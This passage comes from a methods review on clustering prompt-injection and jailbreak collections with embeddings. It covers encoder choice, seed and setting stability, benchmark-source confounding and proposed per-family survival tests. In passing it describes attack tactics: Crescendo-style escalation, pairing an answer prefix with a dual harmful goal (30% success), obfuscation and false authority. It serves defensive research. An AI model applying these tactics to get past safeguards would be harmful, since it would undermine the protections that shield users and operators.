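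*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that accepts instructions, as F2LLM does, but it received none in this experiment. With instructions, Qwen3 might have matched the instructed F2LLM, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen3 is a poor choice. The runs without instructions do show that general rankings are a weak guide. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 75.22 on the English part of MTEB, the standard benchmark for encoders, and F2LLM-v2-14B scores 73.08, yet Qwen3's clusters matched the attack labels less well.

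The labels limit how well any encoder can score. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the moderate scores to the encoders because two runs of the labelling model agreed closely, but both runs could repeat the same errors. The only human check was by the first author, who labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched well on individual techniques, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92. But only 56% of the records had exactly the same set of techniques in both, and each of the 631 categories is defined by an exact set. The sample includes 126 competition entries, which usually combine more classes, so the rate for the benchmark templates may be higher. Even so, clusters that matched the human's labels perfectly would score well below 1 against the model's. There was no second annotator, so it is also unclear how often two people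 would agree.

### k-means and HDBSCAN on the same vectors

The researchers also tried three other clustering methods. A Gaussian mixture, which resembles k-means but lets clusters be stretched and overlap, gave almost the same AMI as k-means for each encoding. Ward agglomeration scored 0.388 on the instructed vectors, compared with 0.514 for k-means, so the choice between those two methods mattered nearly as much as the instruction. With Ward, the gap between the two plain encodings also almost disappeared (0.286 for F2LLM and 0.268 for Qwen3).

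HDBSCAN gave very different results:

| Encoding | HDBSCAN clusters | Noise | Silhouette, HDBSCAN | Silhouette, k-means | AMI, HDBSCAN | AMI, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM, plain | 4 | 70% | 0.319 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.363 |
| F2LLM, instructed | 2 | 7% | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.093 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3, plain | 16 | 81% | 0.403 | 0.088 | 0.014 | 0.261 |

Someone choosing a clustering by silhouette would pick HDBSCAN on the Qwen3 vectors, which has the highest silhouette in the table but the lowest agreement with the labels. That silhouette covers only the 19% of templates that HDBSCAN kept, and leaving out the rest can raise the score a lot. Suppose a collection has 1,000 prompts, 190 of them copies of two templates. Copies of the same template are 0.05 apart on average, and the two templates are 0.50 apart, so each copy has a silhouette of (0.50 − 0.05)/0.50, or 0.9. The other 810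 prompts have no clear groups and score about 0.1 each. A method that must place every prompt averages about 0.25, while one that discards the 810 as noise averages 0.9, even though both group the copies equally well.

With the instructed encoding, HDBSCAN kept 93% of the templates but put them all into two clusters. Two large, well-separated clusters can have a respectable silhouette score and still be useless to someone looking for dozens of techniques. The instruction also lowered HDBSCAN's agreement with the labels from 0.135 to 0.093, so the benefit of instructing an encoder depends on the clustering method.

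HDBSCAN probably did badly because it worked on the full-length vectors. F2LLM's vectors have 5,120 dimensions, more than the number of templates, and in so many dimensions few regions contain enough points to count as dense. A tutorial in UMAP's documentation shows this with 70,000 images of handwritten digits. When a simpler method reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN clustered only 17% of them. It was almost always right about those (an ARI of 0.998), but the ARI for all the images, with the unclustered ones counted as one more cluster, was 0.05. After UMAP reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN clustered 99% of them and the ARI for all the images was 0.92.

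The digits example is a good reason not to treat the PIAtlas comparison as evidence against HDBSCAN in general, although digits form unusually clear groups and the tutorial warns that UMAP can split real clusters. Harandizadeh and colleagues reduced their embeddings to five dimensions before clustering, and HDBSCAN left out 29% of the red-team transcripts, far less than the 70% and 81% it discarded from the plain encodings in the PIAtlas comparison.

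### Clusters that follow the benchmark

To see what the clusters had in common, Damianakis and Psounis went through every pair of templates and counted how often the two shared a cluster. They did this for the three k-means clusterings and for a two-dimensional map of the instructed embeddings, which k-means divided into ten clusters. The figures are percentages of pairs:

| Clustering | Same benchmark, same techniques | Same benchmark, different techniques | Different benchmarks, same techniques | Different benchmarks, different techniques | All pairs |
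|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, 10 clusters | 97.8 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| F2LLM instructed, 33 clusters | 47.8 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| F2LLM plain, 33 clusters | 19.5 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 plain, 33 clusters | 11.0 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

On the map, two templates with the same techniques share a cluster in 98% of cases if they come from the same benchmark, but in only 0.3% of cases if they come from different benchmarks, compared with 15% for all pairs. For example, one cluster consists of 800 ASB templates and another mainly of 738 templates from two other benchmarks, TaskTracker and SEP. The same two techniques, a plain command and emphasis on its importance, dominate both clusters.

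The 15% includes pairs from the same benchmark, so it makes the 0.3% look more unusual than it is. A fairer comparison is with pairs from different benchmarks that use different techniques, which share a cluster 1.3% of the time. Templates from different benchmarks are still no more likely to end up together when they use the same techniques, either in the map or with any of the three encodings.

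The instruction made this separation stronger. Within benchmarks, it worked as intended. Templates with the same techniques became about five times as likely to share a cluster as those with different techniques, up from less than twice as likely. But the published figures imply that pairs from different benchmarks fell from about 14% of the pairs that share a cluster in the plain encoding to about 3% in the instructed one. Perhaps the encoder treats a benchmark's characteristic phrasing as part of its rhetorical strategy.

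The 98% also calls for caution because ASB accounts for about two-thirds of all same-benchmark pairs, so the figure may largely reflect how well the map separates five repeated wrappers. Even that separation is incomplete, since one map cluster holds 800 ASB templates, only half of which imitate a trusted source. The researchers also chose the mapping method because it agreed best with their labels, and UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means a poor choice for UMAP output because the groups aren't necessarily round. The results for 33 clusters in the full space are weaker but don't have these last two problems.

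Qwen3's clusters are the least related to tactics. Within a benchmark, templates that used different techniques were slightly more likely to share a cluster than templates that used the same techniques. Leftover topic words, such as ASB's tool names, may be the reason.

An analyst who pools several collections will therefore tend to find a separate family for each collection, even when they share a single tactic. STAR's comparison of red-teaming efforts and Bennion and colleagues' comparison of five safety benchmarks showed a similar pattern, but their sources also differed in what people had asked for. Here the payloads have been removed, and the labels confirm that many of the separated templates use the same techniques, so differences in requests or tactics can't fully explain the separation.

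### Can the source be removed?

The same problem occurs in ordinary text, where a fairly simple correction works. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give the example of a political scientist who clusters senators' tweets and bill summaries together and gets some clusters of mostly tweets and others of mostly bills. They attribute this partly to training batches that often come from a single source, which means the encoder is rarely trained to bring together texts on the same subject from different sources.

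They describe an embedding $X$ as a sum of parts:

$$X=B_zZ+B_cC+B_uU+\varepsilon$$

Here $Z$ is the content the analyst cares about, $C$ is the known source, $U$ is other, unrecorded influences, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The matrices $B$ determine how strongly each part affects the vector. Multiplying two vectors to get their similarity also multiplies their source parts, so two texts can look alike merely because they come from the same source.

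The correction, a method called LEACE, looks for the matrix $P$ that changes the embeddings least while removing every linear trace of the source:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

The condition on the right means that no linear classifier can identify the source from the corrected vectors better than always guessing the most common source.

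Fan and colleagues tested ten encoders on bills, executive orders and newspaper articles that share 21 policy topics. With all three sources pooled, removing information about the source from the embeddings raised the ARI between k-means clusters and topics from 0.096 to 0.205 for MiniLM and from 0.130 to 0.259 for all-mpnet-base-v2, the two encoders most common in studies of attacks. The other eight encoders also improved. Removing source information helped more than switching from MiniLM to all-mpnet-base-v2, which suggests that people who pool collections should address the source before looking for the best encoder.

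Attack collections, which neither this study nor the follow-up described below tested, are a harder case because each benchmark favours certain tactics. In the PIAtlas labels, 82% of the templates from BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents, use social engineering, compared with none of ASB's. Any direction in the embedding space that distinguishes the two benchmarks will therefore carry some information about social engineering, and LEACE will remove that too. Fan and colleagues recognise that the correction can distort the remaining content when content and source are related. The correction should be safest where the sources use similar tactics in different proportions, and riskiest where a tactic occurs in only one source.

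LEACE also requires a record of where each text came from, which can get lost as people merge and republish datasets. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested ways to correct embeddings without that record. In one version, they ran k-means first, treated the clusters as if they were the sources, and removed information about them from the embeddings. On two sets of Swiss legal texts in three languages, this worked as well as using the true languages. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three publishers, it left more information about the source than using the true publishers did. A linear classifier scored 0.699 at telling the publishers apart, compared with 0.615 when the correction used the true publishers, where 0.5 is guessing.

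I would not use the k-means version on attacks. It depends on the most obvious clusters being the unwanted ones, but in the instructed PIAtlas embeddings the clusters combine benchmark and technique, so removing them would remove much of what the analyst was looking for. Kiepura and colleagues found that more flexible classifiers could often still identify the source after linear ones had nearly failed. When the sources are known, it is safer to cluster each collection separately and then have people match the families across collections. That takes more reading, but it keeps the analyst from mistaking a benchmark's style for a tactic.

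### Choosing an encoder for safety text

Other comparisons of encoders on safety text are less informative about clusters. Bennion and colleagues tried MiniLM and MPNet on their five safety benchmarks, each with two distance measures and two dimensionality reduction methods. Several combinations had statistically similar silhouette scores, so they chose the fastest, MiniLM with UMAP. They did not check whether the two encoders grouped the same prompts together, or which grouping better matched human labels.

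The PIAtlas results suggest that silhouette scores are a poor basis for choosing an embedding model. With k-means, the plain F2LLM and Qwen3 encodings have nearly identical silhouettes (0.091 and 0.088), but their AMI with the labels differs by 0.10. Damianakis and Psounis correctly report that the clearest k-means clusters also matched the labels best, but this agreement depends on the one instructed encoding, which ranked first on both measures.

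*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) combined several encoders with standard classifiers to detect jailbreaks and got the best overall results from Snowflake embeddings and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The best encoder for detection may be mediocre for clustering, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can rely on a few useful dimensions, whereas k-means uses all of them.

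If an encoder's distances don't reflect what the analyst cares about, another option is to fine-tune it. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) fine-tuned an encoder to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then classified new prompts by their distance to a set of prototypes, which are representative points in the embedding space. This method was 94.1% accurate on the WildGuardMix dataset and 80.5% on BeaverTails, compared with 94.4% and 82.2% for a trained classifier on the same embeddings. After fine-tuning, distances can evidently carry most of the information needed to identify harmful prompts. The same approach could probably separate tactics, given enough labelled examples, but the clusters would then tend to reproduce the labelled tactics, which makes them less useful for discovering new ones.

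Analysts can also use a generic encoder only for the kind of similarity it captures well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studied injections found on web pages, and analysed what attackers wanted separately from how the attacks worked. To group prompts by aim, the study embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and clustered them with DBSCAN, because prompts with the same aim often had little wording in common. Two researchers then labelled each cluster. To classify how the attacks worked, the study used a fixed list of techniques. A separate language model estimated whether each prompt fitted the description of each technique, and people reviewed the results. This method can't discover a technique that isn't on the list, but it avoids using one set of distances to represent both topic and tactic.

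Instructions let a researcher ask both questions of the same collection, but the collection has to be encoded again for each one. Damianakis and Psounis needed less than half an hour to embed their 4,663 templates on a single workstation graphics card. At that rate, their full corpus of 444,498 attacks would take up to two days per instruction. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) proposes a faster method that transforms existing embeddings to fit a new instruction. Its clustering tests used news articles and Amazon reviews, so how well it works on attacks is unknown.

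### Do the encoders agree with one another?

Damianakis and Psounis compared each clustering with their labels but not with the other clusterings. Two encodings could match the labels equally well and still group the templates differently, if each recovered different techniques.

The pair counts set a minimum for the disagreement. Among templates from the same benchmark with the same techniques, 47.8% of pairs share a cluster in the instructed encoding and 19.5% in the plain one. So at least 28% of these pairs are together in the instructed encoding but apart in the plain one, even though the model, texts and number of clusters are the same. Between the instructed F2LLM and Qwen3, the minimum is 37%. Random starting points for k-means may explain some of this, but the gap between 0.34 and 0.51 in the five-seed averages suggests that they aren't the main cause.

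That difference is large enough to cast doubt on families found with only one encoder. Hossain and colleagues, for example, supported their cyberattack categories with a clustering and a chart of the similarities between categories, but both came from the same MiniLM embeddings, so the chart doesn't independently support the categories. A second encoder would have been a better check.

It is still unknown how much the jailbreak families in earlier sections would change with a different embedding model. The PIAtlas templates are injections, mostly from benchmarks, and may behave differently from long role-plays copied between forums. The experiment also didn't include all-mpnet-base-v2 or MiniLM. Since the researchers have released the labelled templates and their scripts, adding those two encoders and calculating the AMI between every pair of clusterings would take fairly little work.

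## How random seeds and settings change the clusters

A clustering pipeline can produce different attack families from the same collection of texts and the same encoder, depending on random choices inside the algorithms, their settings, and which texts the analyst samples or removes as duplicates. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from ordinary text such as tweets. It shows how the methods tend to behave, but not how much any particular set of attack families would change.

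### What happens when only the seed changes

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. In k-means, these choices set the starting centres. Each later step can only tighten the clusters, so runs with different starting centres can get stuck in different local optima, groupings that no single step can improve. HDBSCAN has no random step of its own, but UMAP's random sampling gives it a slightly different layout each time. A small shift in the layout can move a text across a cluster boundary or join two dense regions that were separate.

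Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, measured how much the random seed changes clusters of 38,639 Twitter biographies of at most 160 characters. They sorted the biographies into ten groups with three methods, ran each method with 50 seeds, and calculated the AMI between runs. LDA averaged only 0.25, so its groups were largely different from one run to another. A Gaussian mixture averaged 0.79 on MiniLM embeddings and 0.91 on vectors from Doc2vec, an older method that learns its vectors from the collection itself.

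The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to LDA. The figure captions suggest that for the other two methods, only the mixture's seed varied and the vectors stayed fixed, although Doc2vec's training is also random. LDA also works poorly on short texts because they share few words. Still, 0.25 is low enough to make a single LDA run hard to trust. The sixteen Tensor Trust strategies came from LDA, so it would be useful to know how many reappear with another seed.

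For pipelines like BERTopic, Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, puts the ARI between runs at about 0.72. Egger gives no table or description of the runs behind this figure, and the paper proposes a rival method, so on its own the number would be weak evidence. But three papers that used UMAP and HDBSCAN for their own analyses found nearly the same. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) covers misinformation tweets, *One note in three* (2026) covers findings about AI scribes, and Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, clustered the descriptions of AI agents registered on blockchains. A fourth, *PASM* (2026), got a higher figure on hurricane-evacuation data, which aren't text:

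| Source | Data | Runs | Clusters | Average ARI between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* | Tweets | 10 | 42–48 | 0.709 |
| *One note in three* | 618 findings | 3 | 17–21 | 0.727 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 13,983 descriptions | 5 | 58 in the main run | 0.705 |
| *PASM* | Evacuation decisions | 20 | 6–11 | 0.876 |

Xiong and colleagues also show that most of the disagreement between runs came from descriptions that moved into or out of the noise. When they counted only the descriptions that HDBSCAN had clustered in both runs, the ARI rose from 0.705 to 0.969. The tweet study gives a similar explanation, that borderline tweets move to a neighbouring cluster or into the noise while a topic's main words stay the same.

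If attacks behave the same way, the names of large families should be fairly reliable, and their exact sizes less so. Harandizadeh and colleagues used very similar UMAP settings on Anthropic's transcripts, and 29% of the transcripts ended up as outliers. Another seed would probably still produce topics for racism and theft, but many borderline transcripts would be assigned differently. The 0.969 score slightly overstates the agreement between runs, because when one run labels a whole small family as noise, all its texts drop out of the comparison and the loss doesn't lower the score.

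### Why a fixed seed isn't enough

Fixing the seed usually makes a result repeatable. *ibUMAP* (2026) reports a test of several versions of UMAP, each run five times per dataset on up to 71 datasets. With a fixed seed, the standard version gave identical output every time, but one version for graphics cards gave different outputs on one dataset. Without a fixed seed, no version gave identical output in all five runs on any dataset. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of web-page designs, adds that clusters can change with the version of the software library, so analysts should record the versions they used.

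But a repeatable result is only one of those the pipeline could have produced. The AMI values for MiniLM embeddings in the biography study formed about three peaks, which Miller and Alexander think may correspond to three local optima. Someone who always used seed 42 would get the same grouping every time and never see the others. Fixing the seed also does little to keep the clusters stable when the collection changes, because adding or removing a few prompts can lead the algorithm to a different optimum.

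Trying several seeds and publishing the best-looking result is worse than using one seed without trying others. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026), which clusters web queries, avoids picking the best-looking result by using a seed whose quality score was near the median for its settings.

### What the attack studies report

Only one of the attack clusterings described in earlier sections appears to come with results from several seeds, and none appears to come with a measure of how well two runs agree. Damianakis and Psounis repeated k-means with five seeds on their instructed embeddings. The ARI between the clusters and their labels averaged 0.404, with a spread of 0.048. They used ten sets of starting centres for each seed, and k-means normally keeps the best result, so a pipeline with a single start would probably vary more.

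Clusters can change between runs even when their score against the labels stays the same. Suppose a collection has four families of 100 prompts each. One run merges families A and B, and another merges C and D. Both runs have an ARI of 0.71 with the correct labels, but the ARI between the two runs is only 0.46. Egger's test of BERTopic has the same limitation. BERTopic's agreement with known categories had a standard deviation of only 0.026 across three seeds (measured by normalised mutual information, which is AMI without the correction for chance), but which texts were grouped together could have changed much more.

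Agreement between runs doesn't show that the clusters are correct, because an algorithm can make the same mistake every time. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) reports a test that ran LDA 50 times on each of 50 simulated collections with known topics. The runs generally agreed with one another more than with the known topics. In the biography study, Doc2vec was the most stable method, but 39 reviewers rated its clusters below LDA's, and one Doc2vec cluster was a group of biographies that used rare words. Similarly, clusters that follow the source benchmark, as those in the previous section did, could be perfectly stable and still reveal little about tactics.

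### Settings usually matter more than seeds

In *One note in three*, changing the seed gave between 17 and 21 clusters, while 24 combinations of settings gave between 17 and 54 and left between 33 and 119 findings unassigned. The combinations varied UMAP's number of neighbours, HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, and its "minimum samples", the number of neighbours it uses to determine whether a point lies in a dense region. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, 60 combinations produced between 3 and 12 groups of web pages, although some instability is to be expected with only 73 pages.

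Quality scores don't necessarily show which setting is right. In the study of web queries, the two top-ranked settings scored 0.358 and 0.341 on DBCV, a quality measure for density-based clusters with a maximum of 1. Both left 36% of the queries as noise, but one produced 102 clusters and the other 182. An analyst who counted attack families with the 182-cluster setting would report nearly twice as many as with the other, although the two settings scored almost the same.

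The minimum cluster size can also make clusters look stable. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applies BERTopic to 270,926 Reddit texts with a minimum cluster size of 541, about 0.2% of the collection. HDBSCAN found six dense regions however many topics the researchers requested, and five of six runs were identical. The runs presumably shared a seed, since unseeded UMAP runs almost never match exactly. They do show that requesting more topics can't recover groups that the minimum size has already excluded. In Damianakis and Psounis's corpus of 444,498 attacks, a 0.2% minimum would prevent any tactic with fewer than 889 examples from forming its own cluster, whatever the seed.

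*ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a more reassuring result on data closer to attacks, namely wrong answers and other failures by language models. It tested 25 combinations of HDBSCAN settings and checked whether pairs of failures stayed together. Median consistency was high for all four models, and the paper concludes that its failure groups aren't sensitive to the settings. That may be true of the largest groups, but the measure seems to leave out failures that HDBSCAN labeled as noise, and a small group contributes so few pairs that losing it would barely affect the median.

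In *Moving Past Single Metrics*, Miller and Alexander (2025) tested the effect of the number of clusters, $k$, by running a Gaussian mixture on about 30,000 political Twitter biographies with every $k$ from 1 to 20. The AMI between clusterings at consecutive values of $k$ was mostly 0.7 to 0.8, so adding a cluster usually split an existing group and left the rest alone. One group of strongly pro-Trump biographies persisted from $k = 6$ to $k = 11$.

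They also scored each new cluster by the largest share of its texts that came from a single cluster at the previous $k$. Only eight of roughly 200 clusters scored below 0.5. This measure works well for finding clusters drawn from many earlier ones, but it can miss a small family that a larger one absorbs. Suppose clusters of 950 and 50 texts become three. The 50 texts join 300 from the large cluster, and the remaining 650 split into two clusters. The new clusters score 0.86, 1 and 1, an average of 0.95, even though the small family no longer has its own cluster.

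### Why two-dimensional maps add distortion

In *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) made 38,941 two-dimensional maps of three ordinary text collections, using six ways of representing the texts and four ways of reducing the dimensions, including UMAP. They compared 42,817 pairs of maps that differed in one respect, such as the seed, one setting, or a little noise added to the word counts. For UMAP, they tried 2 to 200 neighbours and minimum distances from 0 to 0.99.

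Atzberger and colleagues found that small changes to UMAP's settings considerably changed which texts were close neighbours, but had much less effect on the overall arrangement. Changing the minimum distance hardly affected how well the known categories separated. When only the seed changed, UMAP kept the overall arrangement more stable than any other method, but t-SNE, an older mapping method, was much better at preserving close neighbours. The study compared maps, not clusters, so any conclusion about attack families is an inference. Broad regions such as "hate speech" should be fairly robust, but a family of twenty prompts is probably more fragile because it depends on close neighbours.

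Clustering the two-dimensional map itself adds another problem, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another. Suppose four attack families are equally different in the original embeddings, and UMAP places them at the corners of a square. Opposite corners are now 1.41 times as far apart as adjacent ones. An algorithm that must produce three clusters will merge two adjacent families, and which families are adjacent may depend on the seed. In five dimensions, up to six families can be equally far apart, so the five-dimensional layouts that BERTopic users often choose reduce this distortion.

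STAR compares red-teaming efforts by clustering a two-dimensional layout, so its clusters could change with the random seed. Fixing the settings in advance doesn't prevent accidental boundaries. The boundary between the "racism" and "demographic hate" clusters, for example, might well move with another seed.

### Changing the collection

Resampling shows whether the clusters depend on a few particular texts. Miller and Alexander (2025) clustered a random 80% of the biographies 100 times and compared each result with the full clustering using AMI. They did the same with 100 other seeds, and with 100 random selections of 80% of the embedding's 384 dimensions to see whether a few dimensions were responsible for the groups. Agreement stayed high in all three tests and changed little as the number of clusters rose above ten. They used one collection and one clustering method, and warn that the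 stability may be a feature of their data.

Removing duplicates can change the collection far more than dropping a fifth of it. Xiong and colleagues started with 98,702 usable descriptions, 49,187 of which came from a single template. Merging exact copies and then texts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 left 13,983. Copies form dense clumps and pull k-means centres towards themselves. In UMAP, if a text has more than 15 copies, all 15 of its neighbour links can go to those copies. The group then has few links to the rest of the collection, so its position on the map means little. Attack collections are full of copied templates, so rerunning the clustering with a stricter or looser definition of a duplicate is at least as important as rerunning it with another seed.

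### A test for individual families

A global ARI or AMI can't show which families are reliable. A better test follows each family through many runs:

1. Choose a reference run by a rule fixed in advance, such as the seed with the median quality score, and name its families.
2. Change one thing at a time: about 50 seeds, a range of settings, at least one other encoder, and about 50 random subsamples of 80% of the texts.
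3. In each run, find the cluster that best matches each family.
4. Report how often each family returns, separately for seeds, settings, encoders and subsamples, alongside the average ARI or AMI and the range of noise.

For the matching, let $J(F,C)$ be the Jaccard similarity of family $F$ and cluster $C$, that is, the number of texts in both divided by the number in either. The survival rate over $R$ runs is then

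$$S(F)=\frac{1}{R}\,\#\left\{r:\ \max_{C}\,J(F_r,C)>0.5\right\}$$

where $F_r$ is the part of the family that was in run $r$'s sample, $C$ ranges over that run's clusters, and # counts the runs that meet the condition. The threshold of 0.5 has a practical advantage. A cluster that passes it must contain more than half the family, so no family can match two clusters in the same run.

Here is an example with 1,000 prompts and ten seeds. Five runs find four families. The other five are identical except that they merge the smallest family, fake error messages, into false authority:

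| Family | Prompts | Best match in the five merged runs | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 500 | 0.94 | 10 of 10 |
| Role-play | 300 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Coded wording | 170 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Fake error messages | 30 | 0.06 | 5 of 10 |

A run with the small family and a run without it have an ARI of 0.94 and an AMI of 0.95. Averaged over all 45 pairs of runs, the ARI is 0.96 and the AMI 0.97. One of the four families is missing from half the runs, yet most readers would take these scores to mean that the clustering is stable. If the reference run were one of the five merged runs, the family wouldn't be on the list, so it is worth checking the other runs for recurring clusters.

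A family with a low survival rate may still be real. In this example, the thirty prompts stay together in every run, and only their separation from false authority is uncertain. A table of how often each pair of texts shares a cluster would show 100% within the small family and 50% between it and false authority. Egger's method builds such a table from many runs and derives a single consensus grouping from it, which cut the spread of scores across seeds to 0.007. But the consensus must either include the small family or leave it out, so analysts should also publish the table's main results.

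*Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) shows why it helps to check clusters individually. The study ran k-means with 20 seeds on gene data from kidney tumours, matched the clusters between runs, and calculated each cluster's average Jaccard similarity. The silhouette score was highest at two clusters, but the rare groups that recurred across runs appeared only with five, eight or ten, so choosing $k$ by silhouette would have missed all of them.

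Estimates of a family's stability also depend on the number of runs. If a family appears in half of all runs, there is a one-in-four chance that three seeds will all produce it or all miss it. With 50 seeds, the standard error of a 50% survival rate is about 7 percentage points. The extra runs take little compute, since new seeds and settings can reuse the same embeddings. In the tweet study, the whole pipeline took less than a minute for 10,000 tweets on a consumer graphics card.

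With HDBSCAN, subsampling can remove a small cluster by taking it below the minimum cluster size. The smallest topic in Harandizadeh and colleagues' clustering had 152 transcripts, and the minimum was 150. An 80% sample would contain only about 122 of them, so HDBSCAN couldn't find the topic unless the minimum were lowered in proportion, to 120. Even then, about a third of samples would contain fewer than 120 of them. A change of settings can also split a real family in two, which lowers its best match to 0.5 or less. It therefore helps to record whether a missing family split, merged with another or was labelled as noise.

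Clusters of copied attacks survive random subsampling too easily. If one competition player wrote fifty near-identical prompts, a random 80% sample will contain about forty of them, and those forty will almost certainly form a cluster again. Where the data identify contributors, as Anthropic's transcripts do, the analyst can leave out a random fifth of the people instead of a fifth of the texts. If a cluster disappears when one person's texts are left out, it reflects that person's template rather than a common tactic.

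## What the clusters miss

A survival test covers only the families that a clustering has found. It can't reveal an attack that never formed a family or show that one family mixes attacks that work in different ways.

### Rare attacks

HDBSCAN leaves rare attacks in the noise, while k-means assigns them to whichever cluster is closest. Damianakis and Psounis's ten-cluster map of their 4,663 injection templates shows the second problem. About 250 templates use obfuscation (disguising the text with codes, odd spellings or another language), yet no cluster consists mainly of them. Going by the published shares, about 90 are in a large cluster of plain commands, another 90 are in a cluster labelled "mixed", and the rest are in three others. The "mixed" cluster also holds about 250 of the 391 templates that specify the form of the reply. It is therefore one of the best places to look for both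 kinds of template, though a hurried analyst would probably skip it because of its name.

With HDBSCAN, the simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the noise. If a tactic makes up a share $p$ of the noise, the chance that $n$ random texts include at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Harandizadeh and colleagues set a minimum cluster size of 150 when they clustered Anthropic's transcripts, so a tactic with only 100 transcripts couldn't form a cluster. Their clustering left out 29% of the transcripts as outliers. If all 100 of the tactic's transcripts were among these 11,365 outliers, a random sample of 300 outliers would have a 93% chance of including at least one. The sample would probably include only two or three, and the reader would still have to notice the tactic. Finding more examples would then be easier, because a search for the first example's nearest neighbours covers the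 whole collection, regardless of cluster boundaries.

### Attacks that combine tactics

Rare tactics are also hard to isolate because attackers seldom use them alone. Of the 252 obfuscated templates, 248 also belong to at least one other PIAtlas class. The published shares for the six classes add up to 191%, so the average benchmark template belongs to 1.9 classes. The average is 3.3 in a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. A method that gives each attack one label therefore loses about half of the class labels in the benchmarks and more than two-thirds in the competition sample.

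Jailbreak conversations have the same problem. *Guarding the Guardrails* analysed 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Conversations that used any technique drew on an average of nearly two of the paper's seven technique families. The most effective pair of techniques was telling the model how to begin its answer and setting a harmful goal beside a legitimate one. Attacks succeeded in 6 of the 20 conversations that used this pair (30%), compared with 14% of all conversations. The sample is small, but giving each conversation only one label would have hidden the combination.

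WildTeaming's extraction step is one remedy, since each described tactic can join its own cluster. Another is to split the attack into spans, the units that Damianakis and Psounis label. A span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one aspect of an attack, such as its apparent source or the reason it gives for complying. Embedding the spans separately would let one attack appear in several clusters without anyone having to paraphrase it. Obfuscation is an exception because it rewrites the words of another tactic's span, so an analyst would have to decode the text first.

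### Conversations that escalate

Some attacks unfold over a whole conversation. In a Crescendo attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions and uses the model's replies to move gradually towards the harmful request. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that no single turn looks unsafe. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, gradual escalation belongs to the data poisoning family, which had the highest success rate of the seven families (17.2%). It succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations where students used it alone.

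A single embedding of the whole conversation represents such an attack poorly, even if the conversation fits in the encoder's context window. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of full texts with embeddings of their parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the cosine similarity to the full text was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. Writers often put their main point first, which could explain some of this, but when *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested shuffled sentences, whichever came first still had the most weight. An escalating attack begins with harmless messages, so the conversation may end up in a cluster about history or chemistry homework.

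Embedding each turn separately and averaging the vectors gives the end of a conversation as much weight as the beginning but discards the order of the turns. A conversation that moves from the history of a war to homemade weapons has the same average as one with the same turns in reverse.

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a jailbreak detector performs when it averages the vectors for a conversation's turns. They tested on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. A classifier that used the average caught 75.6% of the jailbreaks. When they replaced the averaging with a small network that receives the turn vectors in order and can also use individual words, the detector caught 92.1%, and false alarms fell from 4.6% to 2.8%.

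But the gain may not come mainly from the order of the turns. The network can also give some turns more weight than others, and Hu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to averaging, which dilutes the few turns that matter. They trained the network on nearly 99,000 labelled conversations, whereas people usually use clustering because they have no labels.

An option that takes less compute is to embed the opening, middle and closing thirds of each conversation separately and concatenate the three vectors. The distance between two conversations would then depend on how much their corresponding thirds differ. Human-written collections sorted by tactic, such as the 537 multi-turn jailbreaks in the MHJ dataset, would be a good test of whether this helps.

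### Codes, other languages and meaningless suffixes

An embedding model learns from ordinary text, so it may place an encoded prompt by how its characters look. Two unrelated requests written in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, could end up close together and far from their plain-text versions. Punctuation had a similar effect on Toyer and colleagues' first clusters.

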